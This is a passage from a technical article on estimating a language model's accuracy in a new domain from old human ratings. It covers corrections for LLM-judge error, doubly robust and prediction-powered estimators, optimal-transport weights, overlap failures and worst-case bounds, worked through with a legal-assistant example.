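*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in precision. It proves that when the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, even subtracting the judge's average error has a smaller variance in large samples than error-rate correction. Error-rate correction divides by s₁ + s₀ − 1, so a divisor of 0.4 multiplies any error in the numerator by 2.5.

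Weak judges also limit how much human labelling the correction can save. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge with using them to measure the model directly. A judge that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable answers must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to have the lower variance, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. An evaluator with only old labels can't yet measure the model directly in the new domain, but the result suggests that a modest number of new labels may soon be more useful than a judge.

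### Judges and reward models outside their domain

A judge's error rates can vary widely between subjects, even with the same instructions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers, using *Youden's J*. J is s₁ + s₀ − 1, the denominator of the error-rate correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

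| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | J in mathematics | J in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, Gemma 4 judged the two models' answers about equally well, but in biology it was much worse at judging Gemma 3's. An evaluator with only the mathematics results would have had little warning of the biology result.

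Using the same judge error rates for both models badly distorted comparisons between them. In biology, Gemma 3 was 0.048 more accurate than Qwen, but Fiedler's estimates of the difference with shared error rates were −0.330 with one judge and −0.218 with the other, and both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. A correction fitted to each model's own labelled answers gave the right sign, but its estimates of 0.13 to 0.15 were too high. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, yet shared error rates produced confident estimates of −0.089 and −0.057. The evidence that the judges' error rates differed between the models was inconclusive there, so checking for such a difference did not prevent the error.

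A judge may overrate its own answers. Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on average, even after calibration.

Reward models are also sensitive to how responses are written. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time on familiar data. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and to 65.7% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones. Guessing would give 50%, so altering the responses removed nearly a third of the model's advantage over chance. Random words are artificial, but a new assistant with a different style also changes the responses. The survey adds that reward models trained implicitly, through direct preference optimization, generalize even worse to another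 model's responses, losing up to 7% in accuracy.

There is little evidence from law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged explanations for the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with one legal expert was at best "fair", meaning a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample had only 30 documents and the confidence intervals were wide, so even those scores are unreliable. Explaining a court's decision is also a different task from advising a client.

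Agreement rates are an incomplete guide because they don't show whether a judge's mistakes cancel out. The judge in the legal example agrees with people on 96% of general-chat answers and 88% of legal ones, but all its mistakes are in the same direction, so the 12% disagreement rate on legal answers becomes a bias of 0.12. A judge that was wrong twice as often, but equally often in each direction, would give the right average.

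Choosing a better judge may also help less than expected. According to *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement with human ratings varied more between languages for the same judge than between judges for the same language. The judges also agreed with one another more than with people. Judges that give the same verdict may therefore share a mistake, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

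Calibrating on source labels does not reliably fix a judge's scores. Afrin and Shihab asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct and measured the average squared error. Across their main set of transfers, the uncalibrated scores had an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Calibrating on 16 labels from the target domain worked better than calibrating on about 24 from the source. A judge can still rank answers correctly when its probabilities are unusable, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves the ranking. Most of these judges were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and automatic rules supplied the labels, so current frontier judges may have errors of a different size.

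### Accuracy estimates without human labels in the target

Image classification researchers worked on the same problem before language-model judges existed. A classifier assigns a probability to every category, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new images, but classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues instead estimate accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on data from the source domain. This corrects for overconfidence that is the same in both domains.

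Other methods use agreement between models. One is to train two copies of a classifier from different random starting points and use how often they disagree on the new images as the estimated error rate. This fails when both copies make the same mistake.

*Fused Reference Alignment Prediction* (FRAP) uses a separate model with broader training, an approach similar to using a language-model judge. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. FRAP first rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's on the unlabelled target images. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores each of the classifier's predictions by how well it matches the average. It uses labelled source data to set a threshold for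 these scores, as Garg and colleagues do, and counts target predictions that score below it as errors.

The table shows how far each method's estimated error rate was from the true one, in percentage points, averaged over 18 sets of shifted images.

| Method | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two copies | 14.9 |
| Importance weighting of source results | 13.8 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
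| Confidence threshold | 8.5 |
| Matching predictions to expected category frequencies, with a threshold | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

FRAP's lead is small, and it was the best method on only 6 of the 18 sets. On LIVING-17, it missed by 5.4 points when the target contained new subgroups, compared with 11.1 for the confidence threshold. With familiar subgroups, FRAP missed by 8.6 points and the confidence threshold by 5.4. On handwritten digits, FRAP missed by 12.4 points and average confidence by only 2.0.

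Much of FRAP's performance doesn't depend on CLIP's predictions. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random probabilities, the average miss rose only to 8.1 points. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels, which is equivalent to using an uncalibrated judge, produced a miss of 10.3 points. Even the best average miss, 6.5 points, is nearly half the 14-point drop from 0.86 to 0.72 in the legal example.

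An evaluator may only need to know in which of several new domains a model will make the most errors. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested such rankings on two tasks, detecting offensive tweets from 15 US cities and classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews in 15 product categories, treating each city or category as a domain. The researchers trained or prompted a classifier with data from one domain. A second model learned from examples to predict which inputs the classifier would get wrong, and they ranked the other domains by the predicted number of errors.

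They compared predicted and true rankings by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best average correlation was 0.635 for cities and 0.392 for product categories, equivalent to ordering roughly 73% and 63% of pairs correctly. Gemma-3-12B, the best error predictor for cities, had a correlation of about zero for product categories. GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell from 0.527 to slightly below zero. Success on one task was therefore little help in choosing a predictor for the other.

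The rankings were more reliable when the classifier's actual accuracy varied more between domains. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.8 percentage points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories, so small prediction errors could reorder the categories. When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the differences, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. The rankings were also more reliable when the error predictor detected the classifier's actual mistakes. An evaluator can't verify either condition without target labels, though a wide spread in the predicted accuracies is at least encouraging.

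Not all of these methods suit an assistant that writes free text. As tested, average confidence, agreement between copies and FRAP need a fixed list of categories with a probability for each, which such an assistant doesn't have. The probability it gives to a particular wording doesn't measure how likely a lawyer is to accept the answer, and two acceptable answers to the same question may share hardly any words.

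The threshold method needs only a score for each answer, so an evaluator could apply it to a judge's scores. The legal service would find the score that 86% of general-chat answers exceed, then calculate the share of client answers above it. Error prediction also transfers in principle, with a judge predicting whether people will reject an answer. But the evidence here for both methods comes from classification, and Rammouz and colleagues leave text generation to future work. Direct estimates with calibration or error-rate correction already apply to open-ended answers, as the experiments on Chatbot Arena show.

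## Doubly robust estimators

In the legal service, the judge's verdicts on the assistant's answers give a direct estimate of 0.84, which has little random error but is 0.12 too high. Weighting the old ratings gives the correct 0.72 on average, but with more random error. A *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct estimate and uses the weighted ratings only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T} f(x_j,a_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} w_i\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i,a_i)\bigr).$$

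The first sum is over the assistant's n_T answers to client questions, which have predictions but no labels. The second averages the residuals (label minus prediction), each multiplied by its importance weight, over the n_S rated conversations from general chat.

The table shows the correction for the uncalibrated judge. Each contribution is the average residual times the source share, with or without the weight.

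| Kind of request | Average residual | Source share | Weight | Contribution, unweighted | Contribution, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | −0.02 | 70% | 0.29 | −0.014 | −0.004 |
| Drafting | −0.05 | 25% | 1.2 | −0.013 | −0.015 |
| Multi-step advice | −0.20 | 5% | 10 | −0.010 | −0.100 |
| Total | | | | −0.037 | −0.119 |

The unweighted correction subtracts the judge's average error, which lowers the estimate only to 0.80. The weighted correction lowers it to 0.72.

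The combination is also more precise than weighting the labels. With 1,000 ratings and 500 client questions, its standard error is 0.036, compared with 0.053 for plain weighting. The judge usually agrees with people, so most residuals are zero and large weights add less variance. With self-normalised weights, the standard error falls only from 0.037 to 0.034. Even unlimited client questions would only reduce the standard error to 0.029, because there are only 50 ratings of multi-step advice.

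Robins and colleagues developed doubly robust estimators in 1994 for studies with missing data. Dudík, Langford and Li applied them to off-policy evaluation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), crediting the form of the estimator to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. They tested it on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen answer per example. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased because the researchers knew the exact probability of choosing each answer, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct estimate had a much larger bias because its linear outcome model fitted poorly.

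### Why the two errors multiply

Let ŵ be the weight the evaluator uses and w the true weight. Write E_S and E_T for averages over the source and target, and m for the average label of a response, which is assumed to be the same in both domains. If the evaluator fixed f and ŵ in advance, the average of the estimator over repeated samples is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{DR}] = \mathbb{E}_T[f] + \mathbb{E}_S[\hat w\,(m-f)].$$

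With overlap, the true weights turn any target average into a source average, so E_T[f] = E_S[wf] and V = E_S[wm]. Substituting both gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{DR}] - V = \mathbb{E}_S[w\,(f-m)] + \mathbb{E}_S[\hat w\,(m-f)] = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[(\hat w - w)(m-f)\bigr].$$

The bias is the average product of the error in the weights and the error in the outcome model. It is zero if either error is zero everywhere, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. Its size is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times that of the outcome model.

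Suppose the evaluator gives multi-step advice a weight of 8 instead of 10. The bias is 0.05 × (8 − 10) × (−0.20) = 0.02, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.74. Weighting the labels with the same wrong weight gives 0.66, and the direct estimate is still 0.84. The formula reduces to the weighted labels when every prediction is set to zero, and to the direct estimate when every weight is set to zero.

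The doubly robust correction helps only if the weights reflect a difference that the outcome model has missed. Calibrating the judge separately for each kind of request already makes the average residual zero within each kind. If the weights depend only on the kind of request, the correction is then zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct one.

Neither part of a doubly robust estimator can correct for a change in the labelling rule or for information that both parts lack, as in Lin and colleagues' overly optimistic estimates for altered mathematics problems.

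### Prediction-powered inference

If every weight is 1, the doubly robust estimator becomes *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a popular way to combine a few human labels with many automatic scores. PPI adds the unweighted average of the residuals to the direct estimate, which gives 0.80 in the legal example. Xiang and colleagues show that its bias is the average residual in the source minus the average residual in the target, which here is −0.037 − (−0.119), or about 0.08.

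Equal weights are enough when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose lawyers rated 100 of the 500 client answers, chosen at random. An estimate from their labels alone would have a standard error of 0.045. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other 400 would reduce that to 0.037. Equal weights also work if the judge's average error is the same in both domains, but an evaluator can't check that without target labels.

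Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, prove that PPI belongs to the class of estimators that Robins and colleagues studied. In large samples, a tuned version is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone, but it generally reaches the lowest possible variance only if the predictor equals the true average label for every case. They recommend it mainly because it is easy to compute. They also extend it to covariate shift, with separate estimators for the labelled population, the unlabelled population and the two combined. The legal service would need the estimator for the unlabelled population.

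The tuning can backfire when the domains differ. The usual tuned version, PPI++, starts from the average source label and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average scores in the target and the source. Chen and colleagues give the λ that minimises the variance when both samples come from the same distribution. For the legal example it is about 0.32, and the estimate is

$$0.86 + 0.32 \times (0.839 - 0.897) = 0.84.$$

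Ordinary PPI, with λ = 1, gives 0.80. The formula for λ treats most of the fall in the judge's pass rate as noise, even though the fall is evidence that the legal questions are harder.

### Cross-fitting

The algebra above assumes that the outcome model and weights don't depend on the labels used to calculate the residuals. If the evaluator fits a flexible outcome model to all 1,000 ratings and then calculates residuals on the same ratings, the residuals will be too small. In the extreme case, the model memorises every label, so all the residuals are zero and the correction disappears, however badly the model predicts verdicts on legal answers.

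Cross-fitting avoids this without setting data aside permanently:

1. Split the rated conversations into, say, five equal groups.
2. For each group, fit the outcome model and the weights using the other four groups and the unlabelled target data.
3. Calculate the doubly robust estimate with the residuals from the group left out.
4. Average the five estimates.

A judge used without further training doesn't need this step, but a calibration curve fitted to the source labels does.

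Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) give this procedure for language-model evaluation in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* and state when its confidence intervals are valid in large samples. The main condition is that the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, so each error can shrink much more slowly than the random error of an ordinary average. With 10,000 data points, for example, two errors of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025, well below 1/√n, which is 0.01. In a direct estimate, an outcome-model error of 0.05 is not multiplied by a second small error, so it can bias the estimate by up to 0.05.

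### When both parts are wrong

In practice, both the weights and the outcome model are usually somewhat wrong, and the correction can then make the estimate worse than the direct one. Suppose a classifier predicts a probability of about 0.93 instead of 0.83 for multi-step advice, which is enough to raise its weight from 10 to 25. The correction becomes −0.27 and the estimate falls to 0.57, which is 0.15 too low. The direct estimate was 0.12 too high.

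In *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), Kang and Schafer re-examined published simulations that favoured doubly robust estimators. They found only one example where, with both parts wrong, the doubly robust method beat both of its competitors, and then only slightly. They also objected that the simulations used an outcome model with almost no predictive power, which made the direct approach look unusually bad. *Comment* (2007), a published reply, says that nobody had claimed doubly robust estimators always win when both parts are moderately wrong. The two sides agree on the mathematics. Neither method always wins because the bias formula contains the product of two errors, which can be larger or smaller than either error's effect alone.

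*Rescuing double robustness* (2025) calls this problem "double fragility" and proposes clipping the correction term by a data-dependent amount, designed to leave the estimator's large-sample properties unchanged when its components are estimated well. Self-normalising the weights is a simpler safeguard that keeps the correction from exceeding the largest residual. In the example with a weight of 25, self-normalising brings the estimate from 0.57 back to 0.69.

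Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on a preference task with the outcome model and the weights each either right or wrong. They tuned a language model to write positive film reviews and estimated how often a sentiment classifier would prefer its reviews to those of the original model. The true rate was 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong outcome model, and probabilities from a model without the fine-tuning for the wrong weights. Over 500 simulations, the estimator with both parts wrong had by far the largest error and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. With one part right, the error fell substantially as the sample grew, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. These results match their formula for the mean squared error, in which the random error shrinks with more data but the product of the two parts' errors does not.

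Even correct weights may not be worth using when a few of them are very large. In Dudík and colleagues' variance formula, weighting adds variance that the direct estimate avoids. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, doubly robust estimates ranked models no better than direct ones.

### Changes in prompts and raters

Guerdan and colleagues designed their estimator for cases where both the conversations and the people rating them differ between source and target. It also allows for ratings missing because some raters gave up or failed attention checks. A judge answers as a person with given characteristics, such as age or expertise, and the outcome model uses this "persona" rating as an input. The persona ratings therefore don't have to be accurate, although more accurate ones improve the outcome model.

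The weight now has to correct for the change in mix and for the missing ratings. Estimating the two separately and dividing one by the other gives unstable results, so Guerdan and colleagues estimate the combined weight β directly. They choose the function β that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_S[C\,\beta(W)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_T[\beta(W)],$$

where W describes the rater and the conversation, and C is 1 if the rater gave a rating and 0 otherwise. In the legal example, requests for multi-step advice contribute 0.05β² − 2 × 0.5β, which is smallest when β = 10, the familiar weight. If general raters skipped half of these requests, the first term would become 0.025β² and the best weight would be 20. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies the same combination of problems, using as benchmarks two doubly robust estimators that each correct for only one of them.

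The table gives Guerdan and colleagues' results on two sets of conversations, averaged over different levels of shift, missing ratings and persona quality. PRISM conversations have helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100, and DICES conversations have harmfulness ratings from 1 to 4. Interval coverage should be 95%. RePPI is a version of PPI that fits a flexible model to the judge's scores but still assumes that source and target are alike.

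| Estimator | Error, PRISM | Interval coverage, PRISM | Error, DICES | Interval coverage, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average source rating | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated in two parts | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
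| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The quality of the weights mattered as much as the doubly robust formula. On DICES, estimating the weight in two parts gave worse interval coverage than RePPI, which ignores the shift.

These tests are partly artificial. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM. The DICES ratings came from people, but the researchers created most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to them. The shifts were also modest, since the average source rating on PRISM differed from the target by only 1.3 points out of 100. The results are therefore better evidence about the intervals' reliability than about large changes of domain. In a further test on DICES with real persona ratings from four language models, the doubly robust intervals did much better than RePPI's, even though GPT-5's ratings correlated only 0.43 with people's.

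With pairwise preferences, two models may never have been compared directly, which leaves no residuals for that pair. Zhang and colleagues correct the estimate with residuals from other comparisons that link the two models, such as A against C and C against B. They weight each comparison using a random walk over the network of comparisons, where the walk is more likely to follow more informative comparisons.

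### OTROPE: weights from distances

All of these estimators still need a good set of weights, and ratios of token probabilities are rarely usable for long responses. OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues' distance-based method, keeps the doubly robust formula but takes its weights from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The procedure has four steps:

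1. Score all the labelled and unlabelled responses with a judge.
2. Turn each prompt and response into an embedding.
3. Find non-negative weights for the labelled responses, adding up to 1, that bring their embeddings as close as possible to those of the new model's responses.
4. Add the weighted sum of the residuals to the average judge score for the new responses.

"Close" in step 3 means a small *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that weight has to move to turn one set of points into the other. Without extra smoothing, each of the N new responses passes a weight of 1/N to the nearest labelled response, so the method uses that response's residual for the new one. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a faster algorithm that spreads each response's weight over several neighbours.

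In the legal example, if the embeddings separate the three kinds of request, half of the client answers have their nearest neighbours among the 50 conversations about multi-step advice. Those conversations together get half the weight, so the estimate is again 0.72.

#### Assumptions and the cost of dimension

OTROPE needs overlap between embeddings, meaning that every region of the embedding space the new model's responses can reach must also be reachable by the old data. This is a much weaker requirement than overlap between token sequences, because two differently worded answers can have similar embeddings.

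The second assumption is smoothness. The residual must depend only on the embedding, and it can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two embeddings. This applies to the judge's errors, not to the labels. In the earlier example, two legal answers differ only in whether the deadline is 14 or 30 days. If the judge grades both correctly, both residuals are 0 and the assumption can hold. If the judge passes both, the residual jumps from 0 to −1 between two nearly identical embeddings.

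Under these assumptions, the estimate converges to the true value as both samples grow. If the old data are also not too sparse anywhere near the new responses, the error is at most of order

$$N^{-1/2} + n^{-1/d_0} + N^{-1/d},$$

where n is the number of labelled responses and d the number of dimensions in the embedding. The *intrinsic dimension* d₀ can be smaller than d, because the embeddings may lie near a lower-dimensional surface. Halving the middle term takes 2 to the power d₀ times as many labels, which means 32 times as many for d₀ = 5 and about 1,000 times as many for d₀ = 10. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes only four times as many. These rates are upper limits, so the real error may shrink faster, but they explain why Xiang and colleagues compress the embeddings before calculating the weights. Compression can also discard details that matter, such as the number of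 days.

OTROPE has its own form of double robustness. If the judge is accurate on every response, the weights hardly matter, because they add up to 1 and so the correction can't exceed the judge's largest error.

#### Results on RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The value was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the new model's answer to one from a pool of opponents. The outcome model was a weighted combination of verdicts from language-model judges with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average absolute error over ten runs, with OTROPE's standard deviation in brackets. The other estimators' standard deviations were at most 0.008. "Mixed" means a pool of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people.

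| Benchmark and new model | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | PPI | PPI++ | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, mixed | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.116 | 0.071 (0.046) |
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.103 (0.077) |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.301 | 0.049 (0.018) |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.010 (0.007) |

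OTROPE had the lowest average error in every row. A much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, had errors of 0.15 to 0.23 without correction. PPI++ did far worse than PPI on Chatbot Arena, probably because its tuning moves the estimate back towards the old models' average, which is also why it fails in the legal example.

On RewardBench 2, the advantage is less certain because OTROPE's results varied so much between runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a run one standard deviation worse than average would have an error of 0.18, more than the average error of any other method except importance sampling. Across ten runs, OTROPE beat the ordinary doubly robust estimator by an average of 0.022, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 0.024. Xiang and colleagues attribute the spread to the use of pools of models, but this can only be part of the explanation, because the spread was larger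 for the single target model than for the mixed one.

For the mixed target with 1,600 labels, the estimator had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.256 using the judges alone and 0.258 using the transport weights alone. Xiang and colleagues expect residuals to vary more smoothly than labels when the judges capture most of what people care about, so using a neighbour's residual would be safer than using its label.

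OTROPE's error also depended on the choice of embedding. The researchers repeated the Chatbot Arena test with simple word and phrase counts in place of the neural embeddings. When the outcome model was a majority vote of the judges, OTROPE's error for GPT-4 rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly above the ordinary doubly robust estimator's 0.105. Its error for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.013 to 0.007. The problem did not arise in the simulations, because the embedding used there contained exactly the features that determined the outcome.

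In all these experiments, the old and new models answer prompts from the same distribution, so they test a change of model, not a change of domain. Xiang and colleagues argue that overlap is plausible because the distribution is shared. Overlap is much less safe to assume in a new domain. If nobody in general chat asked about evictions, the nearest labelled answer to a client's question about eviction might be about cancelling a hotel booking. OTROPE would still use that answer's residual, because its weights always add up to 1. The evaluator can at least check how far apart the matched embeddings are.

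### Conversations with several turns

OTROPE does not yet cover conversations with several turns, but Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the ordinary doubly robust estimator to sequences of decisions. Their method applies the correction once per reply, working backwards from the end. Let h_t be the conversation before reply t, a_t the logged reply, r_t its label and ρ_t its probability ratio. The outcome model Q̂(h_t, a_t) predicts the total of this label and all later ones, and V̂(h_t) is the average of Q̂ over the replies the new model would write at that point. Starting with D = 0 after the last reply, the evaluator calculates

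$$D_t = \hat V(h_t) + \rho_t\,\bigl(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q(h_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

The estimate for the conversation is D₁. Suppose a logged conversation has two acceptable replies, so both labels are 1.

| Reply | Ratio ρ | V̂ | Q̂ | Calculation | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.8) | 0.8 |
| First | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 + 2 × (1 + 0.8 − 1.5) | 2.0 |

Per-decision weighting would give 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 3 for the same conversation, although the maximum total for two replies is 2. The evaluator then averages D₁ over all the logged conversations. If users give only one rating at the end, every earlier label is zero and Q̂ predicts the final rating.

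The estimator is unbiased if the ratios are correct and the evaluator fitted Q̂ on separate data. A good Q̂ reduces the variance, but even with a perfect one, users' unpredictable messages and random variation in the labels still add noise. The recursion multiplies the variance from later turns by the squared ratio of each earlier reply. If the two models differ as much as in the earlier calculation for 300-token replies, where the average squared ratio was about 400, a few turns make the estimate useless. The method is more practical when each turn is a choice among a few tools or reply styles.

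Jiang and Li also describe a version that uses a model of how users respond to remove much of the noise from users' messages. This version has a bias that depends on how wrong that model is. In 2016, Thomas and Brunskill proposed a variant with self-normalised weights, which has a small bias but lower variance. Jiang and Li prove that in some settings no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs, so any large improvement there requires further assumptions or running the new model in conversation.

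## When the old data do not cover the new domain

Weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimators all rely on overlap, which means that anything that can occur in the legal service must also be able to occur in the rated conversations. Suppose one client request in ten is to review a contract, and none of the 1,000 rated conversations involves one. The evaluator then has no old labels to weight for these requests, and an outcome model has to extrapolate from other kinds of request. The evaluator can still give a range for the value, or estimate it for the remaining requests only. Overlap can also fail because a new model writes different answers, and this case has the most experimental evidence.

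### Impossible requests and rare ones

Contract reviews may be impossible in general chat, for instance because it limits messages to 2,000 characters. Overlap then fails, and collecting more ratings from general chat won't help. Contract reviews may instead be possible but rare. If they make up 1 in 2,000 general-chat requests, overlap holds and their weight is 0.10/0.0005 = 200, but a sample of 1,000 requests has a 61% chance of containing none.

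When a type of request is rare in the old data, weighting is still unbiased, but only on average over many samples. Suppose contract reviews make up 10% of client requests and people would accept 40% of the assistant's reviews. The other 90% of requests have the same mix as before, with an acceptance rate of 72%. The true overall rate is then 0.90 × 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.69. In a sample without contract reviews, the plain weighted estimate is about 0.65, because the missing tenth counts as unacceptable. The self-normalised estimate is 0.72, which amounts to assuming that the missing tenth is like the rest. If the sample contains one contract review, the plain estimate is 0.85 if that review is judged acceptable and 0.65 if it is not.

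A sample of 1,000 general chat conversations with no contract reviews can't show whether such reviews are impossible there or just rare. It suggests only that their share is below about 0.3%. The effective sample size stays at 185, so it doesn't reveal the gap either. A better check is to look through the target prompts for any that are unlike everything in the source.

Methods that adapt automatically to a new mix have the same limitation. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The method trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a new input belongs to each known kind, then weights the calibration data to match. With a good enough classifier, the guarantee holds for any mix of the known kinds, even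 one not known in advance. But the classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the known kinds, so it would treat a contract review, which is a new kind, as some blend of short question, drafting and multi-step advice.

In medicine, a complete lack of overlap can make the question itself unclear. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it is philosophically difficult to imagine the untreated outcome of someone who was certain to receive treatment. The legal service does not have this problem, because the assistant can review contracts now and lawyers could rate the results.

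### Why rich text rarely overlaps

Overlap is easy to achieve with three kinds of request but hard with full texts. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied the stronger condition that many estimators need, *strict overlap*. Pool equal numbers of source and target prompts, and let e(x) be the probability that a prompt with features x comes from the target. Strict overlap requires a fixed η > 0 such that

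$$\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is the same as requiring the importance weights to have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. With three kinds of request, the largest weight in the legal example is 10 and η is 1/11. An estimate for the target needs only the upper limit, because general chat can contain requests that no client makes without harming the estimate.

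Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two domains apart with an accuracy above 1 − η, which is 91% here. A classifier that reads the full text of legal questions and general chat might well exceed that limit. Suppose it recognises 95% of legal questions and misclassifies only 1 in 1,000 general-chat prompts as legal. The misclassified prompts then have an average weight of 0.95/0.001 = 950, and a sample of 1,000 ratings contains about one of them.

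Strict overlap also limits the total difference between the domains, however many features the text has. With η = 1/11, the KL divergence between them is at most 1.9. For p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between source and target means is at most 2.85/√p, which is 0.28 for 100 features and 0.03 for 10,000. Small differences that are harmless on their own can therefore add up to violate strict overlap.

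A coarser description of the prompts can restore overlap, but the estimate is then right only if the discarded details don't matter. D'Amour and colleagues discuss two sorts of assumption that can justify discarding them. Among prompts with the same description, either the details don't help to tell the domains apart, or they don't affect the labels. In the formula for omitted-variable bias, the first assumption makes C_D zero and the second makes C_Y zero. If people accept holiday plans more often than advice on evictions, the description "multi-step advice" satisfies neither assumption, and the estimate is wrong even though the three kinds of request overlap perfectly.

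*A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that adding features makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but less plausible that overlap holds. The evaluator can see the loss of overlap in the weights, but needs target labels to confirm that bias has fallen.

### Worst-case bounds

Without overlap, the evaluator can still calculate a range for the value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value into a part that the old data determine and a remainder. In the legal example, the covered requests contribute 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.65. The contract reviews contribute 0 if people reject them all and 0.10 if people accept them all, so the value lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

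Such ranges are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Their width equals the uncovered share of the target, here 0.10, however many ratings the evaluator has. Sampling error widens the range further, so with 1,000 ratings, a 95% interval for the value runs from about 0.59 to 0.80.

The bounds may be enough for a decision. Ignoring sampling error, the legal service can go ahead if it needs 60% of answers to be acceptable, but the bounds are too wide to tell whether it can if it needs 70%. They are much less useful for rare violations. If 0.5% of answers to the covered requests break a rule, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.45% to 10.45%.

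The evaluator can narrow the range by assuming the direction of a difference. If the evaluator assumes that contract reviews are at least as hard for the assistant as multi-step advice, people would accept at most 60% of the reviews, and the value is between 0.65 and 0.71. Khan and colleagues suggest a similar assumption for medicine, where the average outcome may rise or fall steadily with a patient's risk score.

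### Tighter bounds from smoothness

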